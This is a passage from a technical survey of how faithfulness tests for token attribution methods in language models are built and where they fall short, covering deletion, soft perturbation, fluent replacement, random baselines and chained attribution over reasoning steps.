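The second of these results concerns a weakness of every test in this section, which is that the experimenter planted P and so knows to look for it. A developer with an unfamiliar model sees several highlighted words and has to decide which ones shouldn't matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper whose subtitle replies to Adebayo and colleagues, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It compares explanations from models that have and have not learned the cue. Such a comparison can show that the explanations contain information about the cue, but a developer usually has only the suspect model, and a person may miss a difference that a statistical comparison detects.

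Misleading cues may be easier to find in text than in images, because a word is easier to see than a slight blur and a developer can count how often it appears among the top tokens of many texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether people could find such cues, using nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted first names, gendered pronouns, or common adjectives such as "cinematic" in film reviews so that these words predicted the label in training but not in the test set. Each participant looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and could try new inputs on the model.

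Participants identified the planted cue 31.6 per cent of the time with IG heat maps, 3.7 per cent with influential training examples alone, and 47 per cent with highlighted words inside those examples. Token scores helped, but most attempts with IG failed, even though the cue consisted of ordinary visible words and participants knew there was one to find. The study was very small, and each person used a different method for each type of cue, so the exact differences between methods mean little.

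Counting high-scoring tokens over many texts gave a more encouraging result. The same researchers applied IG to tweets that a toxicity classifier had mislabelled, excluded known hate-speech terms, and listed the tokens that most often scored highly. The list included "you", "the", "@", full stops and colons, which nobody had planted as cues. Masking each of these tokens changed the label of between 7 and 14 per cent of the tweets that contained it, compared with 1.8 per cent for masking a random token.

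Attribution may not have been necessary to find all of them. Simple statistics on how often each word occurs with each label, computed without the model, also ranked "the" and full stops highly. Neither those statistics nor a heat map alone could prove that the classifier used the words. The evidence came from masking the words and rerunning the classifier.

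## Tests that remove or replace tokens

Masking can also test a whole ranking. Researchers remove the tokens that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Such tests need no planted cue and no rule of grammar, so they work on any model and any text. But Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may change only because the altered text is strange.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

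The 2020 benchmark ERASER made two measures standard. If *p* is the probability of the label that the model predicted for the full text, and *R* is a set of top-ranked tokens, such as the highest-scoring 20 per cent, then

comprehensiveness = *p*(full text) − *p*(text without *R*)

sufficiency = *p*(full text) − *p*(*R* alone)

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. The probability falls to 0.40 without the top-ranked tokens and to 0.90 with only those tokens. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good, since low sufficiency means that the kept tokens preserve the output. The studies below rescale sufficiency so that higher is better.

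The two measures can conflict when evidence is redundant. Suppose a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb", and *R* contains only "wonderful". That word alone may be enough for a positive label, but removing it changes little because "superb" is still there. Methods that concentrate their scores on a few tokens therefore tend to do better on sufficiency, while methods that spread them over all the relevant tokens tend to do better on comprehensiveness.

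Both measures depend on the size of *R*. A deletion curve avoids the need to choose one size by removing tokens in order of their scores, for instance 5 per cent at a time, and plotting the output after each step. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds tokens in the same order. The area under each curve summarises it in one number.

*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) was an early broad comparison. According to *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), it assessed explanations on faithfulness, consistency of rationales and agreement with human annotations. Newer comparisons apply removal tests to models that generate text. The table shows Huang and Chan's deletion results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of film reviews and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. A higher value means the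 model's answer flipped sooner.

| Method | IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| IG, 16 steps | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Gradient | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |

On both sets of reviews, the plain gradient and IG did slightly worse than random scores. On BoolQ, all three gradient methods beat attention and value zeroing. A developer who chose a method by testing on film reviews would therefore have picked one of the weaker methods for question answering, even with the same model.

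Value zeroing scores a token by setting its representation inside the model to zero and measuring the effect. This is similar to the test, which removes or replaces tokens, so the method's good results on reviews are not surprising. It took about 45 seconds per IMDb review, compared with 0.6 seconds for the plain gradient.

### Soft perturbation

A deletion curve uses only the order of the scores. Soft perturbation also uses their sizes, by treating each score as the probability of keeping a token. With scores *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, the program draws a random number *e*ᵢ for each token and multiplies the embedding by it:

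**x**′ᵢ = *e*ᵢ**x**ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is 1 with probability *s*ᵢ and 0 otherwise

It then measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. With Δ₀ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the two soft measures are

soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ(kept)) / Δ₀

soft comprehensiveness = Δ(removed) / Δ₀

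Δ(kept) is the distance when tokens stay with probability *s*ᵢ, and Δ(removed) is the distance when they disappear with that probability.

Huang and Chan point out that a method's average score determines how much of the text is kept. A method that gives every token a high score keeps most of the text and so preserves the output, however it ranks the tokens. On IMDb reviews with Llama, they found large differences in how many tokens the methods kept.

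| Scores | Tokens kept on average | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores beat every method except Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own hybrid of gradients and attention. But the test kept more than four times as many tokens with random scores as with integrated gradients (IG), so the comparison is almost no evidence of which method found the important words.

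The correction is to make every method keep the same expected share of tokens, π. The program raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals the target:

(1/*m*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ^α = π

where *m* is the number of tokens. It repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve. Raising the scores to a power changes their average without changing their order.

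It does change their proportions, however, so the corrected measure still depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them half as much. With a target of 0.4, the first method's scores don't change, because their average is already 0.4. The second method's scores become about 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. Both methods originally gave the tokens the same relative importance, but one now does better on the test. Rescaling all scores to the same range beforehand would fix this example, but a single extreme score could still compress the rest.

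The word "soft" is also misleading, because it describes only the probabilities. Each random draw sets some embeddings to zero and leaves the others intact, so the model still receives texts with whole tokens blanked out, as in an ordinary removal test.

### Results with the corrected measure

Huang and Chan tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B on the three classification datasets above and two sets of prompts for open-ended text. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. They present Grad-ELLM as strong on comprehensiveness, and it does have the highest average on that metric for the 70B model.

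| Method, Llama-3.1-70B | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |
| Gradient | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| IG | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 |
| Value zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.590 | 0.370 |
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 |

Random scores were clearly last on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness they beat IG, gradient × input and DeepLIFT. On BoolQ, their comprehensiveness was second only to Grad-ELLM's, and with Mistral-7B on SST2 it was the best of any method. Either most of these methods are worse than chance at finding tokens whose removal matters, or the measure rewards something else, such as spreading the removals across the whole text. Huang and Chan argue that their measures do not simply favour spread-out scores, because random scores do poorly. Random scores do perform poorly on sufficiency,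 but the comprehensiveness results are hard to reconcile with this argument.

Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama-3.1-8B depends on one dataset, BoolQ. Without it, value zeroing and attention both average about 0.57 on comprehensiveness, and DeepLIFT and Grad-ELLM both average about 0.55. BoolQ has so much influence because its values exceed 1, which happens when removing part of the text changes the output more than blanking all of it. The measure divides by Δ₀, the change from blanking all the text, so a dataset can dominate an average if the blank input happens to give nearly the usual answer.

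Huang and Chan also tried summing Grad-ELLM's scores over 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and for each model and dataset they chose the number that did best on the same measures they report. They ran nearly all the competing methods at default settings. Some of Grad-ELLM's advantage may therefore come from tuning on the test data, and a fair comparison would choose the number of layers on separate texts.

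A variant of the test holds the attention weights fixed at their values for the original text. In the ordinary version, blanking a token also changes where the model attends, and that shift may itself change the output. Fixing the weights leaves mainly the effect of losing the token's own content. Under this condition, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and the plain gradient had the three best sufficiency averages on both smaller models, and raw attention fell behind them. Huang and Chan conclude that some tokens receive attention without much affecting the output.

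The comprehensiveness ranking in the fixed-weight test again depends on one dataset. Grad-ELLM has the highest average on Mistral, at 0.66, largely because it reaches 1.08 on SST2, where random scores reached 1.03. Over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.56, compared with 0.58 for raw attention.

Small gaps between methods also deserve little weight because the results changed so much between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, random scores averaged 0.379 on sufficiency for Llama, higher than all seven established methods, which ranged from 0.221 to 0.339. That version drew three random samples for each text and value of π, while the current one averages over 15. The number of samples may not be the only difference between the two experiments.

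### Text unlike the training data

All the tests so far blank or delete tokens, and a model that has never seen such text may react to the damage itself. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often altered texts are out-of-distribution. They computed how improbable 200 original texts were under the model and set a threshold that 99 per cent of them stayed below. They counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if its improbability exceeded that threshold.

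The tests used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small open-weight model. One was fine-tuned to classify the texts, and the other was the general instruction-tuned release. The table gives the share of texts that were atypical after 10 to 50 per cent of the tokens in SST-2 sentences were replaced, starting with the tokens with the largest L1 gradient norm.

| Treatment of the top tokens | Fine-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
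|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token in their place | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Mask token in their place | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Deleted | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Rewritten by GPT-J-6B | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Nearly all texts with unknown-word tokens were atypical for the instruction-tuned model, but almost none were for the fine-tuned one. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain this difference by citing earlier research in which fine-tuning weakened a model's general knowledge of language, leaving it less sensitive to changes in style. The low figures show only that the fine-tuned model doesn't assign damaged text an unusually low probability, perhaps because it no longer distinguishes well between natural and unnatural sentences. Its predictions on such text could still be unreliable.

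How strange a text becomes after deletion depends on which attribution method chose the tokens, though deletion looks like the mildest of the crude treatments here. For the instruction-tuned model, deleting the top-ranked tokens made 20 per cent of texts atypical when the ranking came from the L1 norm, 77 per cent when it came from IG and 84 per cent when it came from gradient × input. A deletion test would therefore compare methods on texts damaged to very different degrees. Gradient × input could get a higher comprehensiveness score just because deleting its top tokens leaves less natural sentences.

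One remedy is to train the model on partially erased text, so that removal no longer produces unfamiliar inputs. Some researchers call a model trained this way faithfulness-measurable, because removal tests on it are easier to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh object that retraining can be expensive and is not always practical. Retraining also changes the model, so the attribution method that suits the retrained version may not suit the deployed original. Basu and Chakraborty raise this second objection to F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing.

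### Replacing tokens with fluent text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh instead leave the model unchanged and make the altered text natural. They fine-tuned separate language models as editors that fill in masked words so that the result fits a given label.

1. An attribution method ranks the tokens of a text by how much they favoured the predicted label over the runner-up.
2. The program masks the top 10 per cent, and the editor fills the gaps with words that should produce the runner-up label.
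3. If the classifier's prediction does not change, the program masks another 10 per cent and tries again, stopping at 50 per cent.

The method that needs the least masking counts as the most faithful. On SST-2, with the fine-tuned classifier and Pythia-1.4B as the editor, the L1 gradient norm needed 33.5 per cent on average, IG 45.7 per cent and random scores 44.6 per cent. These averages count every failure to flip the label as 50 per cent. The last column gives the share of labels that the editor flipped.

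| Method | Average masking | Labels flipped | Average masking when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 26% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5% | 56.5% | 24% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 20% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 23% |
| IG, 5 steps | 45.7% | 18.5% | 27% |
| Random scores | 44.6% | 22.5% | 26% |

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values from randomly altered copies of the text. When a flip succeeded, gradient norm, IG and random scores needed about the same amount of masking. The gradient norm did better because it made a flip possible in three times as many sentences. The last column is not a fair comparison of the methods, because the flips that random scores achieved may have been in easier sentences. But because the amounts of masking are so similar, the headline average mostly measures how often the editor succeeded within the cap.

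The gradient norm's advantage was much smaller for the instruction-tuned model. On SST-2, the gradient norm needed 41.4 per cent masking, compared with 40.8 per cent for leave-one-out and 44.8 per cent for random scores. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, no method consistently beat random scores for that model. Even with the fine-tuned classifier, the gap on AG-News was only about one or two percentage points. With Pythia-1.4B as the editor, only 12 to 25 per cent of AG-News labels flipped, depending on the classifier and the method. The other attempts ended at the 50 per cent cap, so the averages could hardly differ.

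An editor can also flip a label without changing the words that produced it. For example, replacing "a" with "hardly a" in "a gorgeous film" would change the meaning but leave "gorgeous" in place. The test therefore favors methods that find positions where new words have a large effect. This suits the gradient norm better than IG and KernelSHAP, which compare the present words with a blank. So the results support using gradient norms to find which words to edit, but are weaker evidence about which words produced the original label.

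IG may have done badly partly because of how Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh implemented it. They used five steps and a baseline of zeros, which can miss much of a token's effect even in the three-token example above. They also computed separate IG scores for the predicted label and the runner-up, divided each set by its L2 norm, and subtracted one from the other. The resulting scores are no longer IG scores for the difference between the two logits, so they need not add up to the change in that difference. KernelSHAP scores were combined in the same way, and IG and KernelSHAP were the two methods that did no better than random scores on SST-2 with the fine-tuned classifier. Testing IG with more steps and the logit difference as its target would help show whether the poor results came from the method or from this implementation.

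Even so, the editors made the comparison of methods more stable. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ranked the methods separately with each of three editors and four crude treatments. For the fine-tuned classifier, all seven rankings were similar. For the instruction-tuned model, only the rankings from the three editors agreed closely. This is a good reason to distrust deletion and masking on general-purpose models, but the editors were trained on the same task in the same way, so their agreement could also come from a shared bias.

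### How the replacement changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty use random token sets as the standard of comparison. They keep the top 20 per cent of tokens, delete or replace the rest, and compute how much of the original prediction survives:

retained share = [*s*(kept tokens) − *s*(empty)] / [*s*(full text) − *s*(empty)]

where *s* is the model's score for its prediction and "empty" means the prompt without the text to be classified. They do the same for 50 random sets of equal size. The method's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats, so 50 per cent is chance level.

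In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" as positive with a score of 0.78, and scores the empty prompt at 0.50, a difference of 0.28. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty prompt, so the retained share is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. Filling the gaps with random words, as in "gorgeous a seductive an", lowers the score to 0.61 and the retained share to 0.39. The same highlighted words have a win rate of 92 per cent with deletion and 68 per cent with random words.

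Comparing comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores with those for random token sets of the same size tests whether a ranking does better than chance. Without this comparison, a high comprehensiveness score is no evidence for the ranking if deleting any 20 per cent of the text would disrupt the output. But the comparison is not a complete control when removing some sets of tokens leaves much stranger text than removing others, as happened in the deletion tests on Gemma.

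Basu and Chakraborty applied the procedure to four English datasets and seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For Llama-3.2-3B on e-SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, changing the replacement reversed the ranking of the two attribution methods.

| Win rate | Deletion | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

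Someone who tested only with deletion would slightly prefer attention, while someone who tested only with random words would reject it as worse than chance. The two versions agreed for Qwen 2.5 on the same task, where attention had a win rate of about 77 per cent under both. Basu and Chakraborty treat 55 per cent as the minimum for positive evidence, and switching the replacement moved attention across that line in five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset.

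Deletion usually gave higher win rates than random words on short texts and lower ones on the longer IMDb reviews. For Llama-3.2, the win rate of attention on IMDb rose from 71 per cent with deletion to 92 per cent with random words. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it more than replacing that portion with other words does.

With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50 per cent. The gradient accounted for 14 of these, half of all its results. Basu and Chakraborty report that the gradient often gave its highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", and ignored words such as "gorgeous". They call all 18 anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, but half were within five percentage points of 50, and a win rate of 49.6 per cent is better described as chance.

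Replacing tokens with random words also produces unnatural text. Basu and Chakraborty draw the words from other examples in the dataset and exclude those that indicate a label, which prevents some contamination but does not produce sentences. A string such as "gorgeous a seductive an" might well count as atypical by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's threshold. Agreement between the deletion and random-word tests is still useful because they disrupt the text in different ways.

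Inserting special tokens did much worse. On GPT-2 with SST-2, the win rate of attention was 60 per cent with deletion and 13 per cent with unknown-word tokens. The second result alone would make attention look far worse than chance, but the Gemma results suggest another explanation, since those tokens made almost every text atypical for the instruction-tuned model.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the replacement. When Basu and Chakraborty changed GPT-2's instructions for e-SNLI, the gradient's win rate rose from 15 to 69 per cent. But GPT-2 answered only 31 to 34 per cent of these questions correctly, about the same as guessing among three labels, so its outputs may have had little to do with the sentences. The prompt might matter less for models that can do the task.

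The methods ranked differently again on BERT. Measured directly by the retained share, LIME did best on SST-2 with 0.62, ahead of IG at 0.49 and the gradient at 0.39. On the longer IMDb reviews, the gradient did best with 0.52, followed by LIME at 0.18 and IG at 0.15. The model architecture and task type were the same in both cases, so even text length can determine which method looks best.

### A further comparison on Llama

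*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replace token embeddings with zeros and track the probability of the correct next token. Disruption is the probability that remains after removing the tokens a method ranks highest, so lower is better. Recovery is the probability when only those tokens remain. They average each measure over different numbers of tokens, then subtract disruption from recovery. The datasets are factual statements to complete, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and IMDb reviews.

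| Method | Facts | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |
| Attention, averaged | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient × input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Random scores | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The plain gradient was slightly worse than random scores on two of the three datasets. This fits Arras and colleagues' agreement tests, where the gradient norm was close to random on smaller Llama models. It contrasts with the gradient's success on the fine-tuned Gemma classifier. IG did far better in this test than in the editing test. The models, settings and forms of removal all differ, so the contrast does not show which matters most.

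LTP, the method Jantsch and colleagues propose, ranked first on every dataset, and they report the same order of methods on five other models. Like LRP, it passes the target logit backwards under altered rules. By default, it assigns half of the credit in an attention head to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. It handles activation functions as LRP does and the softmax as AttnLRP does. The result is very close to AttnLRP, which the comparison does not include, so the table is better evidence for this family of backward rules than for LTP in particular.

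Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that a text with zero embeddings may also be unfamiliar to an instruction-tuned model. As a separate check, they compared LTP's scores for 1,024 attention heads with the measured effect of patching each head's activations. The correlation was 0.80, and the two top-20 lists shared 70 per cent of their heads. But this check tested attention heads rather than tokens, and only on one task, so it does not show whether the token rankings would hold up under more natural edits.

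### Averaging over every possible replacement

Choosing any one replacement seems arbitrary, so another approach is to average over all of them. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) define the score of a prompt token as

score = log [ *P*(response | full prompt) / *P*(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The position stays in the prompt, but its content could be any token in the vocabulary. The lower probability in the fraction is a weighted average:

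*P*(response | token unknown) = Σᵤ *P*(response | prompt with *u*) · *P*(*u* | rest of prompt)

where *u* runs over the vocabulary. A language model predicts a token only from the text before it, so it does not directly give the last factor, which also depends on the text after it. Bayes' rule supplies it: the weight of *u* is proportional to the probability of *u* given the earlier text, multiplied by the probability of the later text given *u*. The model's ordinary next-token probabilities are enough to compute both.

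Suppose only two words could fit a gap, the actual word with a weight of 0.75 and another with a weight of 0.25. If the response has a probability of 0.8 with the actual word and 0.2 with the other, the weighted average is 0.65 and the score is log(0.8/0.65), or about 0.21. Deleting the word instead may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Implausible replacements have little influence on the average, so this definition largely avoids the out-of-distribution problem.

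Predictable tokens, however, can never score highly, because the average always includes the actual token and so the score cannot exceed −log *P*(actual token | rest of prompt). If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99 per cent certain, its score is at most 0.01, even if the model relies on it heavily. A name that the prompt repeats many times would score near zero at each occurrence. This is reasonable for measuring how much information a token adds, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know which tokens the model uses.

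The exact calculation is also slow. The model has to evaluate the rest of the prompt and the response with every vocabulary token at every position, while leave-one-out needs one run per position. Shilpika and colleagues, who tested eight models on seven prompts, suggest using the score to tune the settings of other attribution methods. Seven prompts are too few to show that this would give better settings than tuning with the simpler tests. A method tuned this way would also give predictable tokens low scores.

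## Tests on long answers and reasoning traces

In most of the tests so far, the methods explained a label or a few words. A chat model may write hundreds of tokens, and a reasoning model may write thousands before it gives its answer. Each of these tokens has its own target score. Each also becomes input for the tokens after it, so part of a prompt may affect the final answer only by changing what the model writes before the answer.

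Using the log-probability of a whole passage as the target saves backward passes, but the scores then mix together the reasons for many different tokens. The choice between probability and log-probability also begins to matter. For a single token, it doesn't change the ranking under gradient norm or gradient × input. For a passage,

∇Σₜ *p*ₜ = Σₜ *p*ₜ ∇log *p*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the token at position *t*. Summing probabilities therefore gives less weight to tokens that the model considered unlikely, and these may be the ones a user wants to understand.

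A backward pass over a long text may need more memory than is available. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 coordinates, storing one 16-bit vector per layer for each of 10,000 tokens takes about 2.6 gigabytes, and a backward pass needs several such vectors per layer. Storing fewer vectors and recomputing the rest saves memory but takes more time.

### Influence through the model's own text

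Suppose that, in a prompt, Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" as step 1 and then answers "7". To compute a leave-one-out score for the sentence about the boxes, an experimenter removes it, leaves step 1 in place and measures the log-probability of "7". The model can still subtract 5 from the "12" in step 1, so the score may be close to zero, even though the model needed the removed sentence to write "12".

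Gradients leave out the same effect, because the program picks "12" from the model's probabilities and then looks up its embedding, and no gradient passes through that choice. The gradient of the answer's target score includes the prompt's effect on the hidden states at the position of "12", but not the prompt's effect on which number the model wrote.

Chained attribution tries to recover this influence by also attributing step 1. Suppose a method gives these scores, scaled so that each row adds up to 1:

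| Text to explain | Boxes | Pens given away | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | – |
| Answer | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Direct attribution uses only the prompt's scores in the second row, so the sentence about the boxes scores a seventh as much as the other one. Chained attribution takes the 0.60 that belongs to step 1 and shares it out according to the first row:

boxes = 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.59

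pens given away = 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.41

The order is now reversed. For a longer text, let **A** be the matrix of direct scores, with a row for each sentence to explain and a column for each earlier sentence that may have influenced it. The chained scores are

**A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = **A**(**I** − **A**)⁻¹

where **I** is the identity matrix and **A**² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, **A**³ through two, and so on. The sum ends because no sentence depends on a later one.

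The multiplication assumes that the part of a step influenced by the prompt is also the part that influences the answer. If the prompt had included an instruction to answer in French, that instruction might strongly affect the wording of step 1, while the answer depended only on the number in that step. Chaining would still attribute part of the answer to the instruction. To measure the full effect of each sentence, an experimenter would have to remove it and have the model write everything again.

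Direct attribution can find the boxes if the target is the whole response, because the target then includes step 1. But it also includes steps that had no bearing on the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (*Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, 2026) cut reasoning traces short at each step, without using gradients, and found that the answer usually settled well before the end and that later steps barely changed its probability.

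*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a model that reasons about images. The evidence for the model's answer was an officer's cap, which influenced the answer through generated words such as "wearing" and "badge". Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the generated words raised it to 51st, and summing all paths raised it to 2nd. This is one selected example, and a person decided that the cap was the relevant evidence, so it mainly shows that chaining attributions can produce a more plausible map.

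Yuan and colleagues' wider tests show that tracing paths through the reasoning isn't always better. In a deletion test on the image patches of MMStar, a set of questions about images, lower scores are better. AttnLRP, which does not trace paths through generated tokens, scored 0.384. FlashTrace, which follows a limited number of reasoning steps, did slightly worse at 0.394. Their own method, VTRACE, adds up all paths and scored 0.352, but it also computes the direct scores differently, so tracing paths may not account for all of its lead.

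### Direct and chained scores from the same method

A fairer comparison uses the same direct scores with and without chaining. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, made this comparison for five base methods. Two used gradients, namely IG with 20 steps and an end-of-text token as the baseline, and IG multiplied by attention weights. The other three replaced sentences. Perturbation replaces a sentence with end-of-text tokens and measures the drop in log-probability. Context length probing instead measures the change in the whole output distribution. ReAGent replaces the sentence with words predicted by another language model.

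Their framework, CAGE, averages token scores into sentence scores, sets negative scores to zero as Grad-ELLM does, divides each row by its sum, and then applies the formula above. Walker and Ewetz show that without the zeros and the scaling, scores can cancel out or grow enormously as they pass along the chain.

The tests used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B on two datasets: MorehopQA, whose questions require several facts from a long text, and Facts, where the model must list 3 of 9 claims. Results were scored with two deletion measures, RISE and a variant that also accounts for the sizes of the scores. Chaining did better in all 40 comparisons, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. It also did better in all 80 further comparisons, which covered smaller models and a set of arithmetic problems. The table gives the RISE scores for MorehopQA; lower scores are better.

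| Base method | Llama, direct | Llama, chained | Qwen, direct | Qwen, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| Attention × IG | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.383 | 0.369 |
| Context length probing | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Perturbation | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |

Of the two gradient-based methods, attention × IG did slightly better on MorehopQA with direct attribution, and IG did slightly better with chaining. The gaps were at most 0.012, so this reversal may not mean much. On Facts, IG did better in both cases. Among the replacement methods on MorehopQA, context length probing did best with direct attribution, and perturbation did best with chaining.

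Gradient-based scores gained less from chaining than most of the others. Over the 40 comparisons, chaining improved scores by an average of about 6 per cent for the two gradient-based methods and 18 per cent for ReAGent and perturbation. In a smaller test on Qwen 3 14B, chaining lowered the RISE score of attention × IG only from 0.335 to 0.332, and that of perturbation from 0.179 to 0.139.

The choice of base method mattered more than chaining. On Llama, even chained IG did worse than direct perturbation. However, the deletion test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, exactly as perturbation and context length probing do, which gives those two methods an advantage.

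The methods ranked differently in a test where the relevant sentences were known. Walker and Ewetz inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of arithmetic problems and treated all the original sentences as relevant. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its score was between 0.5 and 1.5 times what it would be if the total score were split equally among the relevant sentences. The table shows the average proportion of relevant sentences covered.

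| Base method | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, direct | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| IG, chained | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Perturbation, direct | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Perturbation, chained | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Chaining improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons across the five methods, and the three in which it reduced coverage all involved gradient-based methods. Direct IG covered about twice as many relevant sentences as direct perturbation on three of the four models, but did worse than perturbation in most of the deletion tests on the same problems.

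But a method can also do well on this measure by spreading its scores evenly. With three relevant sentences and two distractors, equal scores give each sentence a share of 0.20. That is within the accepted range of 0.17 to 0.50, so the method would achieve perfect coverage without distinguishing relevant sentences from distractors. IG may therefore have done well because its sentence scores were nearly equal. Comparing the average score of relevant sentences with that of distractors would show whether they were.

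### Gradient norms against learned attention weights

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared gradient norms with AT2, their method based on attention weights, on longer responses. They scored the parts of a context or of the model's own reasoning for their influence on each sentence of the response. With *a*ₕ(*s*) for the attention that the response pays to source *s* in attention head *h*, the AT2 score is

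score(*s*) = Σₕ θₕ*a*ₕ(*s*)

where θₕ is a learned weight that says how far to rely on that head. To learn the weights, they took 2,000 examples, removed a random half of the sources 32 times in each, and fitted the weights so that the scores predicted the effects. This takes about 64,000 forward passes for each model. An alternative that needs 32 removals for every new response would reach that number after 2,000 responses, so AT2 saves computation only for someone who wants to explain more than that.

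The evaluation used two measures. The first is the drop in the response's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources. The second is the rank correlation, across many random removals, between the sum of the remaining sources' scores and the actual probability of the response. It tests whether adding up scores predicts what happens when several sources are missing.

The gradient method scored each source by the L1 norm of the log-probability's gradient, summed over the source's tokens. AT2 consistently beat it, both for context given to Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini and for the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. AT2 also came close to methods that performed many removals for each response. It did about as well when trained on examples from a general dataset as when trained on examples from the task itself, so it had not simply learned the features of the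 test texts.

The second measure puts the gradient norm at a disadvantage, because unsigned scores always predict that removing a source will make the response less likely, while removing a distracting passage can make it more likely. AT2 also had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of removal that the test used. These results are a good reason not to use gradient norms to predict the effects of removals, but they provide little evidence about gradient × input or IG, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not include.

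Gradients weren't faster at this stage either. On Llama-3.1-8B, AT2 took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass. This implies that the backward pass took several times as long as the forward pass, whereas in the translation example by Liu and colleagues the backward pass was faster. A developer who chooses gradients to save time should time both passes on their own software.

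AT2 is a direct method, so it can indicate which sentences of the reasoning influenced an answer but does not attribute those sentences to the prompt. In the pens example, it might correctly identify "3 × 4 = 12" but not the parts of the prompt that led to it.

### Fitting equations to removed steps

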